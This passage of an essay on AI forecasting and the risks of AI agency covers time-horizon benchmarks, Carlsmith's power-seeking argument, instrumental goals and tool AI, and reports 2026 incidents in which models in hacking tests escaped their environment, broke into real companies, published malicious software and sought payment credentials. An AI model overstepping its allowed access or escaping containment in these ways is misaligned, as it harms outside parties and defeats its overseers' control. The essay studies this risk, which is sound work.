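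A larger problem for forecasters is that METR's main tasks are tidier than most work. They are self-contained, and a program can usually check the result. The people whose times serve as the human baseline also lack an experienced employee's background, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

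The November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs clearly useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Scoring an argument is closer to knowing than to acting, so a lack of agency does not fully explain the weakness. Nobody can check the answers to either task automatically, which makes both tasks hard to practise by reinforcement learning.

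### Finished projects and a smoother index

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index came out. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

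If every project consisted of 100 independent steps, this 39-point rise would require reliability per step to go from 96.4 to 99.1 per cent. Real projects don't have this structure, but the calculation shows that a small improvement on single steps could produce a large jump without agents acquiring any new faculty.

The Epoch Capabilities Index looks much less dramatic. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks by estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the two. The best model's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra, a lead of about four months' progress at that rate. In Anthropic's comparison on the Remote Labor Index, GPT-6 Astra scores about 21 per cent, half of Fable's score.

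The Epoch index and the time horizon can describe the same progress. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months while the index rises 14 points a year, each doubling corresponds to about four points. Yet a forecaster who saw only the index might expect steady, undramatic change, while one who saw only the horizon might expect explosive change. Benchmarks rank models well, but their units don't measure how much more useful one model is than another.

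Nor does the Epoch index measure knowledge alone. It includes agentic tests, and the factor analyses described earlier found that most acting skill rises with everything else. Splitting the index by subject is more informative. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. (Lee's overall score for Astra, 166, is lower than Epoch AI's November figure.) Even the leaders can fall short in an ordinary job. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

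### What happens when researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides the most useful recent figures, which are internal estimates of how often coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates in the first two rows below. The other rows come from fitting the type of curve METR uses to those two rates, treating the bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

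| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve through two points gives only a rough estimate, especially for tasks much shorter than those in the data, but the contrast is large. The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly changed. An employer willing to discard half the results would therefore see rapid progress, but very little if four out of five had to be good.

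*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different method. Naam converts models' scores on the Epoch index into METR-style horizons and compares these with data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The best model available on 1 September has a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal figures must be about 12 and 9 minutes.

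Lack of skill does not explain all of this difference. People may step in because they have changed their minds, and some delegated tasks may be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses in an addendum. If more than one in five were impossible, no agent could succeed 80 per cent of the time at any task length. By contrast, people have completed most of the benchmark's tasks. A fair comparison would give the same delegated tasks to people with the same instructions and no chance to ask questions.

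Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's estimated success rates range from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Agents do best at monitoring, even though watching a long run and responding when something goes wrong requires persistence, which critics often say they lack. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers' agents cost up to $23,000 a day.

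In September, before these estimates appeared, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet this definition with a success rate of 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours, because "can" requires only some successes and "well-defined" excludes much of what researchers delegate. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but people there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

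### Three forecasts that depended on agency

In a 2023 essay, the mathematician Sarah Constantin predicted that agentic general AI was more than ten years away. She argued that an agent needs a model of the world, the ability to reason about the effects of its actions, and goals that survive a change in its concepts. Chess programs illustrate the last problem, since one that has learned the game from one notation for positions can't recognise it in another. She thought the necessary advance would probably come from a few unconventional theorists, since the many engineers improving neural networks had little incentive to look for it.

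The deadline is still years away, but much of the reasoning now looks wrong. Agents complete week-long software tasks, thanks to the kind of incremental work that Constantin expected to fall short. Lampinen and colleagues showed that even passive training can teach a network to experiment and use the causal links it discovers. A critic of the essay had suggested in 2023 that video games could supply that sort of experience cheaply. The point about goals has held up better, because the length of the tasks an agent can complete doesn't show whether it would keep the same aim after revising its basic concepts. But fixing a program doesn't require that ability, so agents can have large economic effects without it.

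Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion in 2021. He described an agent as a feedback loop in which a planner gathers data, money and other resources, then uses them to gather more. He argued that this loop is useful for so many goals that developers who select for general ability will get agents unless they deliberately avoid them. He also predicted that people who use AI tools will eventually lose to AI agents, which can use the same tools without waiting for a person. He compared the person to a passenger in a car, whose muscles don't help move it.

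A small advantage in agency can decide the outcome because growth compounds. If two companies start equal, and one's resources grow by 12 per cent a month while the other's grow by 10 per cent, the faster-growing company will be almost three times as large after five years. But if it starts a thousand times smaller, it will need about 32 years to catch up. How soon the advantage decides the outcome therefore depends on the starting positions and on whether it lasts.

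Kokotajlo was right about the direction of the industry, which has worked hard to turn chatbots into agents. But the passenger comparison is premature, because OpenAI's researchers still have to help with more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they delegate.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, used this view to forecast specific dates. In it, agents become superhuman programmers in 2027 and speed up AI research, which soon produces superintelligence. The forecast relied on agents' time horizon growing faster than exponentially. The reasoning was that someone who can manage a very long project may need few new skills to manage one twice as long.

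The dates are very sensitive to this assumption. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. All the doublings together then take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite. If each takes 5 per cent less time, the total is 80 months, and if they all take the same time, the horizon never becomes infinite. In the AI Futures Project's later model, changing the corresponding parameter alone can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

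At first, progress fell short of the scenario. In August 2025, commenters responding to tdo pointed out that GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon was 25 minutes, while the faster-than-exponential curve predicted four hours by the end of that year. The best score on a test of fixing software faults was about 75 per cent, against a predicted 85. The forecasters replied in *tdko's Shortform* that correcting a bug in their model improved its fit to earlier data but made its prediction for GPT-5 slightly worse. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024. Progress had sped up, but without the very large jump that had seemed possible.

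Progress in 2026 was faster again. *AI 2027* is only about three times ahead of the benchmark trend it was meant to extrapolate, which is five or six months at the current rate. The error looks much larger in Naam's comparison, where the scenario's horizons are 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. But METR-style estimates for the same companies' models are already 33 and 41 times those internal figures, so most of the discrepancy is between benchmark tasks and delegated work. *AI 2027* has done rather well as a forecast of agentic coding tests, but its story requires agents that can take over research, and the tests were a poor guide to that.

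### Slower forecasts

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel that included experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of past predictions) when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

The word "every" matters a great deal here. If AI had a 99 per cent chance of overtaking the professionals in each of 100 occupations by some date, and those chances were independent, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of overtaking them in all 100 by then. The chances are not independent, since one advance can help in many occupations. Still, the date depends on the slowest occupation, and AI could transform most office work long before then. The panel also answered before the autumn's results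 in mathematics and before the Remote Labor Index passed 40 per cent.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November, did know about those results. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Erdil also gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert. A forecast with a late median can still include a substantial chance of very early change, so two forecasters with the same median may disagree about what to prepare for.

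Google DeepMind provided the most direct evidence for the slower view. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above trend, which the company attributed to computing power and organisational investment.

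This is good evidence that writing code differs from advancing research, but a steady index doesn't show that agents contributed nothing. If each further point requires more research than the last, progress would have slowed without additional help, and agents may have kept it steady. To know whether they did, DeepMind would need to estimate how fast it would have advanced without them. The company's own account has also become less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. A METR study of Anthropic found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, according to Newsroom America, but Anthropic had METR redact what Naam calls the most compelling evidence.

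The disagreement between fast and slow forecasts is only partly about whether to extrapolate AI's knowledge or its ability to act. Forecasters who follow agentic benchmarks tend to expect change early, while those who look at whole occupations or a company's total output tend to expect it later. But changes in occupations and company output also depend on adoption, computing power and the time experiments take.

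### What to track separately

A forecaster can learn more from several simple measures than from one index. Accuracy on separate questions shows what models know. Time horizons at 50 and 80 per cent, on the same tasks, show whether agents are becoming more reliable or only completing longer tasks some of the time. The share of delegated work they complete without help shows how much of this carries over to messy tasks, provided someone also measures how often people succeed under the same conditions. The share of their own mistakes that agents notice and repair is worth measuring separately, since it can raise completion rates without any gain in knowledge. A company's rate of research progress shows whether the tasks agents finish speed up its research. If agents doubled the pace of progress across the industry, the Epoch index should rise by about 28 points a year instead of 14, as long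 as further points don't become harder to gain.

An experiment could test directly whether a model's skill at acting still lags behind its knowledge. Researchers would have a model attempt unfamiliar jobs, such as moving a website with an odd configuration. They would then list the decisions each job required, including when to check something and when to stop, and ask the same model about each one separately. If it answered 99 per cent correctly and a typical job had 20 decisions, it would finish about 82 per cent of jobs, assuming errors were independent. A completion rate of 50 per cent would show a large lag. A rate of 82 per cent or more, across many kinds of messy work for which developers had not specially trained the model, would show that the lag had gone.

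## Whether the danger of AI lies in agency

Bengio and colleagues expect the worst danger from AI to grow if agents' skill at acting catches up with their knowledge. This danger is loss of control, in which a system pursues something people did not intend and they can no longer stop it. They argue that loss of control requires all three pillars of agency. A system without much intelligence could not outwit the people trying to stop it, one without affordances could not carry out its plans, and one without goals would have no reason to make plans. If they are right, removing any one pillar removes most of the danger, however strong the other two are.

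That follows if a pillar disappears, but designers more often weaken one. Halving a pillar's strength doesn't necessarily halve the risk, as it would if the risk were the three strengths multiplied together. For example, a system that needs only ten servers to do serious damage is just as dangerous if it can reach five hundred instead of a thousand. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reject any universal formula of this kind. They treat capability, autonomy, access and persistence as conditions for one route to catastrophe, in which the AI acts by itself, and point out that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy.

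### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, works out the case for loss of control in more detail, and also requires three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, with the help of a world model. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to predict what would happen if the system gained more computing power, say, or stopped people from switching it off. The argument then runs as follows, with 2070 as the deadline:

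1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but look attractive to use anyway.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, of more than a trillion dollars in total.
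5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability of about 65 per cent and the whole argument about 5 per cent, and raised the total to more than 10 per cent in 2022. The original figures imply a probability of about 8 per cent that the other five premises are all true if the first is, or roughly 60 per cent for each if all five are equally likely given the ones before. If each of the five were 80 per cent likely instead, the total would be 21 per cent. Moderate disagreement about each premise can therefore produce a large disagreement about the conclusion.

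These conditions don't include affordances. On Carlsmith's definition, a system that can only answer questions is an agentic planner if it chooses its answers to promote an objective, but a system that writes an excellent business plan on request is not one unless it wrote the plan to bring something about. This definition is closer to Bengio's account than it looks, because a persuasive system that can talk to people may get them to act for it.

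### Why goals lead to other goals

The fourth premise depends on instrumental goals, which an agent adopts because they help it reach other goals. Suppose an agent has to move a website by Friday. It will do better if it has more disk space, an administrator's password and a spare server, and if it is still running on Friday. Nobody has to give it a desire for resources or survival. It has a reason to get the password because it ranks a finished move above an unfinished one, its world model predicts that the password makes finishing more likely, and it chooses actions by their predicted results.

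Agents with very different goals can share instrumental goals, such as staying switched on. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Switching the agent off leads to one of them, and leaving it on keeps the other nine within reach. If agents ranked the ten outcomes at random, nine in ten would have a favourite that required staying on. But developers do not choose goals at random, and an agent that most prefers to switch off when someone asks would have no reason to resist. An agent whose task ends in a minute would also gain little from acquiring more computing resources.

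Seeking power must also be worth the risk. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, a later essay by Carlsmith, adds the agent's incentives to the conditions and assumes that a rational takeover attempt needs a realistic chance of success. Suppose the agent has a 95 per cent chance of finishing the move without the password and 99 per cent with it, but there is a 10 per cent chance that someone notices the theft and switches the agent off. Stealing the password would lower its chance of finishing to 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent. If the agent becomes so skilled at carrying out actions that the risk of discovery falls to 1 per cent, stealing the password raises its chance from 95 to 98 per cent, so power becomes worth seeking even though the goal is the same.

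A model can know that a stolen password would help achieve a goal, and say so to anyone who asks, but this knowledge leads to a theft only if something has the goal. Once a system does have goals and makes plans, however, more knowledge can make it dangerous. AlphaGo plans very well but represents nothing beyond the board, so it cannot plan to stay switched on. Carlsmith notes that training a system on internet text is a poor way to keep it ignorant of its strategic situation. If a system that already had goals and made plans became dangerous when it learned about its situation, it would be odd to say that the danger lay only in agency.

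Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because a system that seeks power would work against the people trying to stop it. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not oppose the people cleaning it up. A system that does not seek power likewise will not resist when people try to stop it, and it can do only as much harm as its existing power allows.

### Does intelligence bring goals with it?

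In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a more demanding list of traits that make a system dangerously goal-directed. The system must understand that it is part of the world and affects it, consider many possible plans, including long ones, and choose among them by their outcomes, including effects that are far away or long delayed. It must also work as a unified whole toward the plan it judges best, and be able to change the plan when circumstances change. Each trait is a matter of degree, and a very intelligent system could lack some of them. For example, a system trained only on physics data might have an excellent world model that did not include itself.

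Ngo argued that agency does not simply emerge from intelligence, but develops only if training selects for it. Understanding the world and changing it seem closely linked to us because our ancestors survived by acting. But Ngo also expected economic pressure to favour whichever training methods produced the most agentic systems. This second point has proved more important, because developers now train models by reinforcement learning on long tasks, which selects for planning and flexibility. It is therefore little comfort that these traits need selection.

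Goals might also arise without anyone intending them. Carlsmith suggests that training a system hard enough on something like text prediction could produce internal planning, because planning is useful for so many things. Several modules that are not agents could also combine to form one. If one module proposes business plans, another predicts their profits, a third checks whether people would consider them legal, and a fourth assigns the work, the combined system runs a company for profit although no single module pursues profit. But Carlsmith puts most weight on the usefulness of these properties, and says it would be a substantial comfort if systems without them turned out to do the same jobs equally well.

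Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that the goal-directedness customers pay for may not be the kind that leads a system to seek control of everything. That kind belongs to utility maximisers, which always do whatever best serves a fixed ranking of outcomes. No real system can do the necessary calculations, so everything we call goal-directed falls short of this. What Grace calls "weak pseudo-agents" fall far short. For example, a household robot might consist of a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy the house reliably without looking for new ways to make houses tidy or trying to make itself more consistent.

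Grace points out that an agent can correct an inconsistency in its preferences and remain just as inconsistent, which weakens the case that agents will become maximisers by correcting themselves. Take an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears but pears to apples. If it decides to value oranges and pears equally, its preferences are still circular. Grace also expects buyers to avoid systems that pursue goals too zealously, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

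The household robot is a good example of a system that is both safe and useful, but a system made of fixed responses cannot deal with a problem that none of its rules mention, such as a full disk. Dealing with such surprises is much of what people want agents for. Grace also concedes that the market will probably produce more agency than is good for society, because buyers take more account of harm to themselves than of harm to others. In 2022 it was reasonable to imagine that demand would mostly be for systems that transform text and images. By 2026, AI companies were selling agents that work for hours towards an outcome, though these are still far from maximisers.

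Eric Drexler's objection in *The Resource Frame* is that we expect intelligent systems to try to survive because every intelligent creature we know evolved under selection for survival. Developers instead select parameters, designs and training methods for how well they perform tasks, not for the system's own survival. The closest parallel is breeding domestic animals for usefulness and good temper. By default, this selection produces "responsive agency", meaning that a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task and otherwise does nothing. Drexler adds that the argument about instrumental goals applies only to systems that pursue final goals, not to those that only reason about them.

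This is persuasive about inborn drives, but instrumental goals matter because they don't require such drives. The agent that has to finish by Friday has a reason to keep running even if nobody selected it for survival. Drexler accepts the argument where its conditions hold, and grants that reinforcement learning or the imitation of human writing can produce goal-directed behaviour. The remaining disagreement is about how often people will create those conditions. *The Resource Frame* says that the pessimist must show that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, whereas the optimist need only show that some safe design exists. That is the right test of whether safety is possible, but the risk depends on what people will build, and a few dangerous systems could be enough to cause serious harm.

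### Whose goals?

Much of the harm from AI agents so far has come from goals that people gave them, rather than goals the systems held themselves. In November 2025, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune, Anthropic said it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. People supplied the aim of that attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and attempted biological misuse.

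The risks of misuse and loss of control both grow as an AI gets better at acting, but obedience protects only against loss of control. A perfectly obedient agent would never resist its owner, which removes the danger that worries Carlsmith, but it would also do whatever a criminal told it to. An agent that refuses to help criminals is safer in their hands, but it refuses because it has something like a standard of its own, and a badly chosen standard could lead it to resist legitimate owners too. Police and access controls can deal with criminals, while a system's own bad goals are a problem for whoever trains it.

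Misuse can be catastrophic even if the AI has no strategic awareness. A government could decide when to attack, what to conceal and how to respond to countermeasures, and have the AI carry out each step. Such a scheme needs many human decisions, which slows it down and gives others a chance to notice it. As agents take over longer tasks, people make fewer of these decisions, so the scheme can move faster and is harder to notice, even if the agents never acquire goals of their own.

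A third possibility is that a person gives an agent a harmless goal and the agent pursues it by harmful means. The word "agency" covers all three cases, so someone who says AI is dangerous because it is becoming more agentic has not said whether the danger comes from the owner, the machine or the wording of the task.

### The break-ins of 2026

Several of Anthropic's models harmed outsiders in this third way during security tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret information, the "flag". The instructions said there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which models then entered real systems. A search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as severe.

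| Model | What it took its target to be | What it did | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed, and used a leaked password to enter a security company's database | The session ran out of time |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | It recognised the company as real |
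| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company taking part in the exercise | Downloaded users' data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its allowance of text |

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, on the grounds that the models mostly believed they were in a simulation. The later assessment revised that view, finding that the models' reasoning was biased towards this belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models were reckless, willing to risk harm to finish their tasks. Anthropic classed both faults as misalignment.

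Knowledge is the most complicated part of the case. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its session by itself, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the session, the model's reasoning clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could recognise signs that the systems were real, but it had started with the idea of a simulation and explained them away. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took the scanners for scripted characters. This was partly a failure of reasoning, and therefore of intelligence.

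A further experiment is harder to explain in that way. The researchers replayed the session from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it still acted outside its assigned environment about 45 per cent of the time, as before. This resembles the knowing-doing gap in the importer's stock managers, who saw a problem and failed to deal with it. The worrying difference is that Mythos 5 saw a reason to stop and competently carried on. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

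Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but did not know that it lacked permission. It assumed it had permission, questioning this in only 1.5 per cent of replays, and acted against the company in about 69 per cent. Adding a record that the company had existed for years barely changed that rate, but a notice forbidding access reduced it to 23 per cent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

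Affordances clearly contributed. Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. The models were also running without the filters that normally block hacking, so that testers could see what they were capable of. Models can also gain internet access without such a mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 an internet connection and it used the connection to take unauthorised actions. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A skilled enough agent can therefore enlarge its own affordances, so limiting them becomes less reliable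 as agents get better at acting.

Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 had goals beyond the assigned task, and no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. Yet the model developed a chain of instrumental goals, much as the theory predicts. To publish its package it needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number, which required money, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. It eventually found a free email service that required no phone number. A task, a plan and persistence were enough to lead it to seek resources. Grace's weak pseudo-agents would not have looked for such routes.

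Other experiments suggest that the models did not pursue the goal very persistently. When the researchers gave the internal model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of finding its target gone. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but its version of the command did not work. However, acting seemed to make the models more likely to keep acting. A reminder to stay within the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier. The internal model's decision to stop was also partly luck, since it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of replays from that point.

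The break-ins therefore required all three pillars, as Bengio and colleagues would expect, but the testers supplied the goal. A policy of never giving AI goals of its own would not have prevented them, though a working exit, clear limits or a closed connection might have. Of the traits on Ngo's list, the models showed planning and flexibility, but nothing in the transcripts suggests that they cared about distant or long-term effects. The incidents are good evidence that agents can pursue instrumental goals recklessly, but only weak evidence that they will seek lasting power.

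They also bear on whether the market will restrain overzealous agents. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on tasks that included some impossible ones, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The second did not get this practice, and its training also penalised unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it, but now regards leaving out the practice as a mistake. The company initially favoured immediate usefulness, contrary to what Grace's argument would suggest, but then changed course. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. Those figures are hard to apply to the real world, because the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that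 the situation was fake.

### Harms that need little agency

Some dangers remain even if a system can only answer questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides the risks into misuse by people, misalignment between the AI's goals and ours, and systemic risks that arise from AI's place in society. Only misalignment is about a system's own goals. Misuse includes getting an AI's help to design a biological weapon, where the AI might supply only knowledge. How much that knowledge adds to the danger depends on what the person lacked. Someone with a laboratory and the skill to use it may need only an answer, while someone who has never worked in one may fail even with perfect instructions.

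Mistaken advice can also do great harm even if the system giving it has no goal. Suppose a medical system recommends a dangerous dose in one case out of 10,000. A doctor with that error rate who sees 5,000 patients a year would make the mistake about once every two years. A system that advises 100 million people would make it 10,000 times. Asking another copy of the model gives little protection, because every copy may make the same mistake, whereas doctors make different ones.

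Predictions can be harmful even when they are accurate. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a forecast that influences the election it is about. Or suppose depositors trust a system that forecasts whether their bank will fail. If it announces a 99 per cent chance of failure, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99 per cent of the time. If it announces 10 per cent, most of them stay calm and the bank fails 10 per cent of the time. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the harmful one has a lower average logarithmic loss (0.06, compared with 0.33) because its outcome is more certain. A predictor that learned from the results of its own announcements could therefore come to cause bank failures even though nobody had given it a preference about banks.

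This is a borderline case of agency. If the system learned only from old records, the effect would be accidental. But if training rewarded it for making the world easier to predict, it would favour some outcomes over others. It would then have a goal, and its announcements would be its means of pursuing it. Bengio and colleagues worry about this in their own non-agentic design, and propose asking the system for predictions about an imagined world in which it has no influence.

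Systemic harms can build up without any single bad decision. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler mainly fears systems that become very good at pleasing people, as social media feeds did when companies optimised them for attention. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how institutions might hand over one decision after another until people had no realistic way to take them back. Carlsmith would reply that these harms are easier to correct because the system does not resist correction. That is a fair point about the system, but its owners may resist if they profit from it. An engineered virus can also spread faster than people can contain it, even though it has no strategy.

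If a system kept all its knowledge but lost either its own goals or its ability to act directly on the outside world, the risks would change roughly as follows.

| Risk | If it has no goals of its own | If it can only give answers |
|---|---|---|
| A system resists correction to protect its aims | Mostly disappears | Much smaller, unless it can persuade people to act for it |
| An agent does harm while pursuing a task someone gave it | Little change | Mostly disappears |
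| A criminal uses an agent to break into computers | Little change | Smaller, since the criminal must do more of the work |
| Someone learns how to make a weapon | Little change | Little change |
| Many people follow the same bad advice | Little change | Little change |
| A forecast brings about what it predicts | Smaller, but accidents remain | Little change while people read the forecast |
| Institutions hand over decisions they cannot take back | Little change | Smaller, unless human approval becomes a formality |

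The distinction between intelligence and agency is most useful for the risk in the top row, which Bengio and Carlsmith consider the gravest. It helps with the next two only if one asks separately who supplied the goal and what the system could reach. It is nearly irrelevant to weapons and bad advice, and removing a system's agency to make it safe could make both worse if people trusted the system more and so consulted it more often.

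## Attempts to build intelligence without agency

If an AI system without goals or affordances would be much safer, developers could try to build one that knows a great deal and leaves action to people. Researchers have proposed this in several forms since at least 2011. A tool AI makes plans but doesn't carry them out. Eric Drexler's "AI services" do act, but only on small tasks with fixed limits. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI would answer questions without goals of its own.

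### Tools and services

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, seems to have introduced the idea of tool AI in 2011. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes a later essay in which he used Google Maps as the model. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings and try again. Karnofsky said that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely results and some alternatives. Programmers can separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, so he expected that they could do the same with a very general AI. Such a system would have no reason to trick anyone, because it would be instructed to display the result, not to bring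 it about.

A tool AI of this kind works out the best action just as an agent would and lacks only the means to carry it out, so its calculation can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an engineer asks for the plan that moves a website with the least downtime. Skipping the backup saves 20 minutes, so the best-scoring plan skips it, and a summary that lists only the steps and the downtime leaves out the risk of losing data.

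Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made a general version of this objection in a 2012 reply to Karnofsky. Drivers can take in a route at a glance and know what makes one good, but a plan to cure a disease might have millions of consequences, and the program would have to select a few to display. To select the ones that matter, it would need a good model of what people care about, and building such a model is much of the problem tool AI was supposed to avoid.

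People also check a tool's output less carefully as they come to rely on it. If one plan in 1,000 is harmful and people catch nine in ten of those, one harmful plan gets through in every 10,000. If they later use a million plans and catch only half of the harmful ones, 500 get through. Still, displaying a plan is better than having an agent execute it immediately, because an engineer who reads the plan has a chance to ask about a missing backup before the work starts.

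In a 2019 report on "comprehensive AI services", Drexler proposed a different way to limit agency. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each of which does a limited task with limited time and resources and then stops. Some would develop new services on demand, so together they could do almost anything, though none would have a long-term aim. To move a shop's website to a new server, one service might draft the plan, another check it, a third copy the database with an hour's access to both servers, and a fourth check that the two copies contain the same number of orders. Staying switched on afterwards would not help any of them do its task.

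Connecting the services is the difficult part. When the disk fills up, something has to notice and decide what to do next. If a person decides, the work has to wait for them. If a coordinating service decides, it has to plan, monitor and persist, and the combined system begins to look like an agent, as in Carlsmith's example of harmless modules that together run a company. Drexler replied that competition gives people little reason to hand over their most important decisions, because those are few and rarely have to be fast. That is plausible for choosing a company's strategy, but less so for dealing with a full disk overnight, when waiting for a person would delay the work.

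### The market for agents

The essayist Gwern makes an economic argument that people want results rather than tools. Google Maps users want to be at their destination without having driven there, and good directions are only a substitute for that. A tool leaves a person to complete the job, and that person becomes the bottleneck.

Human involvement can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may delay the use of agents, but expects people to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse than tools.

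Events have supported this prediction. Bengio's September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes how companies train their leading models. The models first learn to imitate human text and images. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for solving problems with checkable answers, completing tasks with software and other people, and behaving in ways that human raters approve of. This is nearly the opposite of training a tool. However, Gwern's argument is about what people will buy, and does not bear on whether a system without goals is possible or safe. It implies that the makers of such a system would have to find customers who value its safety or honesty enough to accept less convenience.

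### How the Scientist AI would work

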